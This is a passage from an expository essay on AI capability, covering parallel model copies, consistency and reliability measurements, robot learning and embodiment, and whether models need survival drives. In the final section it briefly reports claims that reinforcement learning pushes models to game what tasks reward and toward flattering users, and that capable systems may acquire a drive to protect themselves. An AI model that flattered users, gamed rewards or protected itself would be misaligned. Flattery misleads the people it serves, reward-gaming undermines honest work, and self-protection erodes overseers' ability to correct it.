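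The figure of a trillion bits overstates how much knowledge the copies share, because a copy that has studied one book can't pass on more than it learned from that book. The argument doesn't depend on the figure, though. If a thousand copies each read a different thousand books, they can come much closer than a thousand people could to all knowing what is in the full million. Averaging works best while the copies remain similar, and developers already use it when they spread the training of one model over many chips.

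The copies in the Bun port had fixed parameters, so they pooled what they learned in writing, as people do. When reviewers kept finding the same mistake, a new sentence went into the guide, and every later copy read it before starting. This is faster than training a team of engineers but far short of merging what the copies had learned. A copy starting another project would have no information about the port unless someone gave it the guide.

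Hinton's advantage has a drawback, as the measurements of shared errors imply. Averaging gives every copy the same misconceptions as well as the same knowledge. A human team learns slowly and loses knowledge when members leave, but its members have had different teachers and careers, so one of them may notice what the others have missed.

### Whether the gain is in quality or only in speed

Running 64 copies of a model in parallel adds only speed, because one copy could do the same work by taking each part in turn and starting afresh each time. The code would be just as good but would take much longer to produce. In the Bun port, the number of copies could explain all of the time saved. If 64 copies worked around the clock for 11 days, they worked about 17,000 hours in total, roughly three times as many as three engineers work in a year. This is an upper limit, because the machine sometimes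 froze and some copies were idle at times.

Extra attempts and reviews can improve quality, whether they happen at once or one after another. With a reliable checker, a group of copies has a higher intelligence, in the sense used here, than one copy making a single attempt, because the group is at least as likely to succeed at every task and more likely to succeed at most of them. When the copies take a majority vote without a checker, as in the example with 85 and 15 percent, the group is better than one copy at tasks the copy usually gets right and worse at tasks it usually gets wrong, so its intelligence is neither higher nor lower.

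If each copy has no chance of solving a task, adding copies doesn't help, because coverage stays at zero for any $k$. Similarly, KataGo played millions of games against itself without learning to recognize the danger to its rings of stones.

Speed can still change what gets done. Sumner writes that his team would never have ported Bun by hand, because it would have meant a year without fixes or new features. So 64 copies would score higher than one on a list of tasks with deadlines. But Bostrom's collective superintelligence would have to outperform existing groups across many general fields. The port is a single project with an exceptionally good checker.

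Larger models may gain less from working with copies of themselves. As a model improves with training, it solves more tasks alone, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that working in a team then helps less. If the model's remaining errors also become more like those of other good models, a second answer will be less useful as a check, whether it comes from a copy or a different model.

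## Consistency: the same task done many times

If a company can check a model's answers, running 20 copies on one hard problem makes success more likely, because only one copy needs to be right. But when the model processes refunds for 20 customers, all 20 must be right, and each additional refund makes at least one error more likely.

"Consistency" can mean several things. A system may give the same answer whenever it gets the same input, or the same answer when someone rewords the input. It may keep up its quality to the end of a long task. Or it may do as well on its thousandth task as on its first, because it doesn't tire. A system can be consistent in some of these ways but not others. For example, a pocket calculator always gives the same answer to the same input and never tires, but it can't do a sum typed in words.

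### Noise in human judgment

*Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about professionals who disagree when they ought to agree. A 2022 interview with Kahneman in *Issues in Science and Technology* mentions judges who give very different sentences for the same crime and doctors who reach different diagnoses for the same patient.

Kahneman's interest began at an insurance company. He recalls in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) that about 50 underwriters, the employees who set premiums, priced the same realistic cases of financial firms seeking insurance against fraud. To compare two underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. When Kahneman and his colleagues asked 828 executives how much experts' judgments vary, the median guess was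 10 percent, which is the difference between premiums of $9,500 and $10,500. The median difference between underwriters was 55 percent, equivalent to premiums of $7,250 and $12,750, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters, who decide payouts, it was 43 percent.

These figures compare different people, but one person's judgments also vary. According to Kahneman, as summarised in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem*, they shift with the time of day, the day of the week and the person's mood.

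Psychologists had found a partial remedy decades earlier. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas that combined a few facts about each person. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinical psychologist's judgments about which patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. On the whole, the formulas were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

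A formula can be more accurate than the person it imitates because it leaves out that person's random variation. Suppose a psychologist's judgments consist of a rule that correlates with the truth at 0.5, plus unrelated noise. If noise makes up 36 percent of the variance in the judgments, they correlate with the truth at only 0.5 × √0.64, or 0.4. A formula that applies the same rule without the noise correlates at 0.5, but it repeats any mistakes in the rule every time.

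### Why a language model can answer differently

A language model is a fixed formula too, up to the point where it produces a score for every possible next token. Most products then pick the token at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called temperature. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 percent at a temperature of 1, and 88 and 12 percent at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score.

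Small chances of a different token add up over a long answer. If the leading token has a probability of 99 percent at every step, a 100-token answer will contain only leading tokens 37 percent of the time. Many of the other answers will say the same thing in different words, but sometimes a different token early on leads to a different conclusion.

Setting a model's temperature to zero should make every run produce the same output, but often it doesn't. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Errazine's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰. It returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it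 subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1.

Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how a chip groups its additions, which can slightly change how the results are rounded. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identified changes in batch size as the main reason that identical requests get different answers.

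Engineers can prevent this by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size. Morph, which sells a code-editing service it advertises as deterministic, reports that all the runs then matched, with about 34 percent more computing. So whether a model repeats itself exactly depends on its settings and on whether its operator accepts the extra computing, and a small model needs the same precautions as a large one.

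### Eight successes in a row

If a system succeeds at each task with probability $p$, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it succeeds at all $k$ of them is

$$\text{reliability} = p^k$$

A system that succeeds at a task 90 percent of the time has a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. At a 99 percent success rate, the chance is 92 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of succeeding on all eight attempts, the system would need a success rate of about 98.7 percent on each.

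The formula assumes that every task has the same success rate. If a system always succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and always fails at the rest, it has a 90 percent chance of succeeding all eight times at a randomly chosen task. An average success rate can't distinguish this system from one that fails at random, though the two call for different precautions. A company could stop giving the predictable system the tasks it fails.

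### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first times skilled professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

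$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert takes to do the task, $p$ is the agent's predicted chance of success, and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. The constant $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty by how long a person would need, and the agent usually works several times faster.

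On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Aigazine's *AI models now handle 5-hour software tasks autonomously* gives a confidence interval for that figure of just under 2 hours to more than 20 hours. The model's 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes. Between these two horizons, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.5. If that rate held for shorter tasks, the 99 percent horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

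If Opus 4.5 had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, and succeeded half the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of 93 minutes. Its measured 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, so it failed more of the short tasks than a constant risk would explain. Some tasks are probably too hard for the model regardless of their length.

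METR's August 2025 data on GPT-5, which had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fit this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks was 50 percent, it would complete a randomly chosen task eight times in a row about 33 percent of the time. If its success rate had been 50 percent on every task, that figure would be 0.4 percent. Six runs per task can't prove perfect reliability, though, since a model with a 90 percent success rate on a task would pass all six about half the time.

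Newer models have longer time horizons, but METR's measurements have become less certain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11 percent. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The usable figures therefore don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

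METR says that its 50 and 80 percent horizons follow very similar trends, and since 2023 the 50 percent horizon has doubled about every 131 days. If the slope of the curve stays as it was for Opus 4.5, each doubling removes about a third of the failures on a task of fixed length. Success on a 27-minute task would rise from 80 percent to 86, 90 and then 93 percent over three doublings. Reaching 99 percent would take about eight doublings, or nearly three years. This is a projection from one model's curve, but it shows that horizons can grow quickly while models still fail occasionally on ordinary tasks for a long time.

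The time horizon also doesn't compare AI reliability with human reliability, because METR averages only the times of people who completed the task and leaves out those who failed.

### Repeated runs of 15 agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer under the airline's rules, and they used only the 26 tasks that others had checked for errors. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but the reasoning models didn't offer that setting, so some of those models' variation may come from sampling.

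Their measure of outcome consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2p_i - 1)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $p_i$ is the agent's success rate on task $i$. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and as 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that never succeeds at anything is therefore perfectly consistent.

The researchers, most of them at Princeton, also publish scores for each model, such as those in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The paper describes five runs per task, but these scores fit three runs exactly. On that assumption, simple arithmetic gives the last two columns:

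| Model | Average success | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 | 18 or 19 |

Outcome consistency barely rose, because Haiku already failed consistently. But the number of tasks that the models solved every time rose about as fast as average success. Agents have therefore become much more useful over these two years to someone who needs a refund handled correctly every time, even though the share of tasks with mixed results has hardly changed. With only 26 tasks, a difference of two tasks with mixed results could easily be due to chance.

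Results are less favourable on the more open-ended benchmark. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, an agent with 20 percent accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.72, and one with 71.5 percent accuracy has 0.70. At these scores, an agent gets roughly 30 percent or more of the questions right on some runs and wrong on others.

Rabanser and colleagues also calculated an overall score from consistency, how well accuracy holds up under changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but this score improved only slightly, and on GAIA it barely improved at all. Newer models are better at estimating how often they will be right, but on GAIA they have not become better at identifying which of their answers are wrong, which users need to know when deciding what to check.

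Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs differ more. Smaller models could also be more consistent because they repeatedly fail the same tasks. The researchers themselves use consistent failure to explain why some models are more consistent on harder questions.

### The same request in other words

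Rabanser and colleagues tested the effect of rewording by having GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. A formal question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower might become a fragment ending in "latest census pls". The score is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

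On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. Claude 3 Haiku, an old and weak model, also scored 1.00, but it had few successes that could turn into failures. The visible differences are larger on GAIA, where scores in Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* range from 0.70 to 0.94 among agents near the top of the table. A misread instruction does less damage on τ-bench, where only a few actions are possible, than on GAIA, where it can lead the agent to start a completely different search.

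An agent can get a perfect score of 1 even if its answers change, for example by failing five tasks it used to solve and solving five it used to fail. Oddly, the agents handled technical problems better. Most lost little accuracy when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data.

Wording affects people too. Kahneman's earlier research with Amos Tversky found that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved rather than lives lost. But nobody gave people the reworded tasks, so we don't know whether they would have done better than the agents.

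### Consistent and random errors

The randomness of a model's errors can increase even as their number falls. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, which repeats from run to run, and variance is the scatter around that average. They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". For a pass-or-fail test with success rate $p$, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Three invented models show how the measure behaves:

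| Model | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same fifth of tasks | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails every task 20% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Fails every task 5% of the time | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |

The last model is more reliable than the second, but its errors are more incoherent, so greater incoherence does not necessarily mean lower reliability.

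Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In all these tests, the models' errors were more random on questions that made them reason longer or take more actions.

Such questions are also harder, so the researchers compared runs on the same question, separating the longer half from the shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both, but errors were much more random in the longer half. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the randomness, since a run may be long because the model's reasoning has gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose, and errors became slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4.

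The Qwen3 models, which go up to 32 billion parameters, give the best evidence on size because they share one design. Larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the random share of the error stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Squared bias fell with size at a similar rate for all questions, while variance fell more slowly on hard questions.

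An experiment on an artificial task showed this result more clearly. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, they ended closer to that point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seem to have learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a long path there without drifting.

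Averaging can reduce random errors. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. This bias resembles the shared error that limits a vote among copies. Averaging also does little for an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file.

### Where models are steadier than people

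Models have a clear advantage over people because they don't get tired. A model's parameters don't change between tasks, so if each task starts afresh, the model begins the thousandth in exactly the same state as the first. A small model or one of Meehl's formulas has the same advantage, so it doesn't come from scale. Within a single long task, the model's earlier text and mistakes accumulate, and the results can look like tiredness, but a fresh start removes them.

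Models can also surpass people at repeating a judgment exactly, provided the developer fixes the temperature and the order of the additions. If an insurer replaced its 50 underwriters with one such model, identical cases would always get the same premium. But if the model set premiums too low, it would do so for every customer, whereas the underwriters' errors might partly cancel out. None of these studies gave a model the underwriters' cases, so there is no figure for models run with ordinary settings to compare with the underwriters' 55 percent.

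No comparable evidence shows that models surpass people at handling reworded questions or staying on course through a long task. People score above 90 percent on GAIA, where an agent with 75 percent accuracy still got many questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. But the human figure comes from single attempts at the original wording, so it measures average success and is only weak evidence about consistency.

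Larger models fail less often, so they are more reliable on any fixed set of tasks. In Qwen3, however, greater size did not make the remaining errors on hard questions more predictable. Rabanser and colleagues noticed that the qualities which improved most between generations, such as estimating one's own success rate and obeying rules, look like ones developers deliberately trained for. Outcome consistency hardly improved, but developers could train for it too, by rewarding a model for solving a problem on every attempt instead of on average.

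## Robots, and what a body contributes

Nearly every task so far came to the system as text, a grid or a picture, and the system replied in a similar form. A robot also has to move real objects. Critics who think AI needs a body usually make one of two claims. The first is that a system without a body can't do physical tasks such as folding a towel, even if it can describe how. The second is that a system that has never lifted or tasted anything doesn't fully understand what it says, because words such as "heavy" and "bitter" get their meaning from those experiences. A robot might fold towels perfectly without understanding the word "towel", so the two claims need separate evidence.

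### Moravec's observation

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills so much that people use them without effort or awareness. Abstract reasoning is more recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it, but that doesn't mean it is hard for a machine.

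If Moravec was right, machines' abilities should be uneven compared with people's, with physical skill the weakest. We can't tell from his observation whether more computing power and data would improve that skill.

### From pictures to movements

Many of today's most capable robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera pictures and an instruction and produces movements. Google introduced the approach in July 2023 with a model called RT-2, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Its developers took a model that already connected pictures with text and trained it to produce robot actions as well. They then put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. RT-2 had billions of parameters, compared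 with 35 million for its predecessor, and handled new objects and instructions much better. But it also started with what its base model had learned from the web, so its larger size can't explain all of the improvement.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent model from the company Physical Intelligence. A 4-billion-parameter network takes in the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints and pictures from up to four cameras. A smaller network, with 860 million parameters, uses the first network's internal activity to produce the next 50 movement commands together. The smaller network starts with random numbers and corrects them in five steps until they form a plausible movement. Most of the robots carry out 50 commands a second, so each batch covers one second. The robot performs only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new batch based on newer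 pictures, so it can react if the towel slips.

The model learns by imitation. Training makes the recorded movements more probable, given the pictures and the instruction that went with them. The recordings include people steering robots by remote control, earlier models' attempts, and people doing tasks with their own hands. Many show clumsy or failed attempts, and a model that imitated all of them equally would produce an average of good and bad movements. The researchers therefore labelled recordings with their speed, their mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. When they use the model, they ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. Leaving out the labels made the model worse, and so did leaving out the earlier models' attempts, so even poor recordings can help as long as they are labelled as poor.

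Some skills carried over from one robot body to another. The robot-control model π0.7 folded a T-shirt using a pair of long, heavy arms that it had not been trained to fold laundry with. It did about as well as expert operators did the first time they tried the task with those arms by remote control. For some unfamiliar tasks, such as putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person first had to coach the robot step by step. These results come from tests by the company that developed π0.7.

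### Helix 2.5 in 30 homes

The company Figure ran a larger test of unfamiliar settings with Helix 2.5, a model that controls a humanoid robot's whole body. In September 2026, it reported results from 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that had supplied no training data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) lists the rules:

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit |
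|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Folding towels | The four corners of each towel within about an inch of one another | 3 minutes per towel |
| Making a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

The robot got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to it. But it had practised all three chores in other places, so the test covered new homes and objects but not new chores.

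Before that practice, the model had trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people going about everyday activities. Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, according to Леви's *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The column also reports that the model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent. Figure trained a second model with the same design and practice at the chores but without Index, and it succeeded in about 9 percent.

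The all-or-nothing rule probably makes the difference in skill look larger than it was. Suppose a trial consists of picking up 14 toys, and the robot has the same independent chance of success with each. An 84 percent chance per toy gives a 9 percent chance of finishing, and a 96 percent chance gives 56 percent. On that assumption, Index reduced failures per toy from 16 to 4 percent, which is still a large gain. The video probably caused it, because nothing else differed between the two models.

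Figure is the only source for these numbers, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have had no independent peer review. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A household would also want a robot that makes the bed almost every time.

### How far more data might go

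凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that Figure also claims to have found a scaling law for transfer from human video to robots. The results of 9 and 56 percent can't establish one, because many different curves pass through two points. To forecast the effect of another million hours of video, we would need results from models trained on several amounts of it.

The kind of data seems to matter at least as much as the amount. In November 2026, LiberAI (2026) announced Liber-0, a model trained on more than 2.2 million hours of human activity. In one experiment, the company trained one model on 10,000 hours of recordings from a sensor glove and another on 2 million hours of web video, then gave both the same robot practice. The model trained on glove data did better. Video shows a hand opening a drawer, but the glove also measures how the hand moves.

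LiberAI tested its own product, Liber-0, on 60 tasks for which it had no robot demonstrations. The company reports that Liber-0 succeeded in 63.5 percent of trials when it had to pick something up and put it somewhere else, but in only 10.5 percent on the hardest group, which included tasks with many steps.

### What outside testers found

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) reviewed the evidence on robots for Epoch AI. According to roboticists interviewed for the review, robots that pick items in warehouses were already more than 99 percent reliable, because a warehouse can be laid out to suit the robot. Elsewhere, robots usually worked 3 to 10 times more slowly than people, and developers seldom showed that a skill carried over to new objects or places. In one demonstration, a robot lined up a key correctly without looking at the keyhole and unlocked a door, which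 led Rivière and Denain to suspect that it had trained on that particular lock. Laundry folding and tidying were exceptions, since Physical Intelligence had shown both in homes new to its robots.

General language models have different strengths and weaknesses from robot models. The company Artificial Analysis had nine of them control a simulated humanoid by writing code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports the November 2026 results in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms instead of gripping it.

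*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports much the same. When language models moved a simulated arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks. They did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, but that model did better alone on tasks it could already do. No language model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation while each model decided what to do. Without the pause, a model would have had to send about 83 commands a second, and current models manage one every few seconds.

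Larger models generally take longer to produce each command, so scaling could make this problem worse. π0.7 avoids it by leaving the movements to a much smaller network. Figure does something similar. It trained the lowest layer of its earlier system, which handles balance and coordination, entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 environments at once, according to *Introducing Helix 02*.

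Simulated practice may also explain why robots now walk better than they grasp, which Moravec's account doesn't. On his account, walking should be harder to automate, because animals walked long before any of them had skilled hands. But developers can give a robot an enormous amount of walking practice in simulation, while the way a towel folds or a plate slips between fingers is much harder to simulate accurately. The availability of practice may therefore matter more than a skill's evolutionary age.

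Robots seem to lack physical skill mostly because they lack data. Training on human video made Helix 2.5 much better at the same chores with the same body, and some of what robots learn transfers to other bodies. Scaling could supply more of this data, but larger models and more web text probably won't be enough without recordings that capture movement. Robots also need good hands and fast control, which no amount of data provides.

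### The octopus on the cable

Robots becoming as skilled as people would not refute the claim about understanding. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known version of that claim, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language, its marks or sounds, has no way to learn meaning. The paper defines meaning as the connection between those forms and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

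"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, and when the other islander describes a home-made catapult for coconuts, it can get away with praise, because praise has followed similar messages. Then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't invent anything useful.

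This has held up poorly as a prediction about language models, since current models can give sensible advice about a bear and some sticks. But they have read a great deal about both, while the octopus had only overheard two people chatting. Bender and Koller can also reply that useful advice doesn't prove understanding, since the models can still connect words only to other words.

The usual answer is that language reflects much of the world's structure. Someone who had read enough would know that limes taste more like lemons than like bread, and that a piano is harder to lift than a chair, without having tasted or lifted any of them. *Language writ large* takes this view. It grants that language models completely lack a connection to the world through the senses, but suggests that regularities in language itself, which show up at a very large scale, account for some of the models' apparent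 understanding.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes testing the disagreement by comparing the concepts of a system that has only text with those of a system that has senses. A measurable difference would show that the senses contribute something. If nobody can find one, there is little reason to think the senses matter here.

### Ratings of words

Xu and colleagues looked for such differences in a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, first released as the preprint *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023). They asked language models the same questions that people had already answered about roughly 4,400 words. People had rated each word on many features, including emotion, how easily the word brings a picture to mind, how strongly they experience the thing by smell or touch, and which part of the body they use to act on it.

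The models' ratings were close to people's for emotion and for how easily people can picture something. They were less close for the senses, and furthest off for bodily actions, such as those of the hand or foot. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on features related to vision. We would expect this if the models had simply lacked the relevant data. But the models with and without images also differed in other ways, so images may not explain the whole improvement.

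More text of the right kind can also help. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Wu and colleagues trained language models further on some of the human sensory and motor ratings. The models' ratings of words then improved substantially, without a camera or a robotic hand. The models may already have had most of the information and learned how to use it, or they may have learned how people fill in rating forms. In either case, a model can score "lemon" correctly for taste without ever having tasted one.

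Language models still differ from people in how they describe abstract concepts. When people are asked to list the properties of such a concept, they often mention sensations, actions, feelings and other people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments of this kind with 21 language models and found a large and consistent difference from people. But it also found features inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to sensation, feelings and social life. The models seem to represent these things but mention them in different proportions from people.

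People don't learn everything through their bodies either. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that we learn some concepts from experience and others from language alone. Most of us know what a guillotine does without having been near one. People blind from birth also use colour words sensibly, so words that refer to a sense can still have meaning for someone who lacks it. The preprint suggests that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts. A language model with no senses is a more extreme case, but cameras and robots are already giving some models sensory input.

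### Whether thinking and moving come apart

Melanie Mitchell, who regards AI as an alien intelligence, said in 2026 that she doubts cognitive and physical intelligence can be cleanly separated. If she is right, a system that has never moved through the world should have gaps in its thinking as well as its movements.

Berman and colleagues found gaps that fit this. In one set of tests, a trained controller did all the walking for a four-legged robot, so joint control could not explain the language models' failures. The models only had to look through the camera and choose a direction and speed. The best one scored 54 out of 100. Models had trouble remembering where things were and working out where they were themselves. In one task, they had to follow coloured markers to a goal and then find the way back after the markers had vanished.

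Newer models didn't improve on all of these tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but it scored only 3 percent when invisible walls blocked its path, compared with 15 percent for Opus 4.6, so neither model ranks above the other across all the tasks.

Other results suggest that a machine can be good at thinking without being good at moving, and vice versa. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra did very well when a task needed some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It did badly when a task needed precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot models showed the opposite pattern, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*.

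Astra's results on ARC Prize's video games also show that a system without a body can reason well about objects that move and block one another, at least on a grid. This is evidence against a strong version of Mitchell's doubt but not against a weaker one, because current models may have learned much of what a body teaches from pictures and from text written by people with bodies.

Much of what language models don't understand therefore also looks like a result of missing data. Images brought models' ratings closer to people's, and sensors could plausibly do the same for touch and movement. Practice may also fix the failures at finding the way back, though nobody has shown that yet. Bender and Koller's argument is about systems that learn from form alone, so it doesn't apply to a model trained in these ways. If "fully understand" means having felt the weight of something or tasted a lemon,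 more data would not settle whether a model fully understands, since a recording of an experience may not give it the experience. Data about hunger also wouldn't give a system a need to eat, though that has more to do with motives than with meaning.

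## Drives that come from having to stay alive

An animal has to eat to stay alive, and natural selection has shaped its abilities and drives around that need. A language model has no such need. Some researchers think this limits what a model can do. Others think that having to stay alive matters for feeling or consciousness, which is a separate question from intelligence. Some also argue that almost any capable system will have a reason to protect itself, whether or not it is alive.

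### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy's *The space of minds* compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shaped language models. Animals evolved in a dangerous physical world. Selection gave them a drive to keep their bodies working, along with fear, anger, curiosity, a desire for status and offspring, and a large capacity for dealing with one another. Much of this is present from birth. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he points out that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born.

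Language models start by imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for completing tasks, which Karpathy thinks encourages them to guess what a task rewards. Companies also compare versions of a model on many users and favour the ones that people keep using, which encourages flattery. He calls the models ghosts instead of animals because they are digital imitations of people. He thinks developers could and should make them somewhat more like animals.

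He also writes that models "crave" approval. Training can make flattery more likely whether or not a model feels anything, so the comparison is about behaviour and its causes.

### Errors that don't kill

Karpathy uses the contrast to explain why models' abilities are uneven. Animals face many different tasks and can die if they fail at any of them, so evolution pushes them towards general ability. A model faces no such threat when it miscounts the r's in "strawberry". If this explanation is right, models' abilities should stay uneven for as long as failure has such minor consequences for them.

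That error has mostly gone. In July 2025, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) still listed counting characters among the simple problems that confused the most advanced models. By November, leading models gave the right answer when asked directly, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). But a misspelling with an extra r and a stray parenthesis misled Google's Gemini, and there were signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. These examples are screenshots chosen to show failures, so we can't tell from them how often models fail.

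Some open models still count badly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested models including Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, and found accuracy close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same answer, usually 1.

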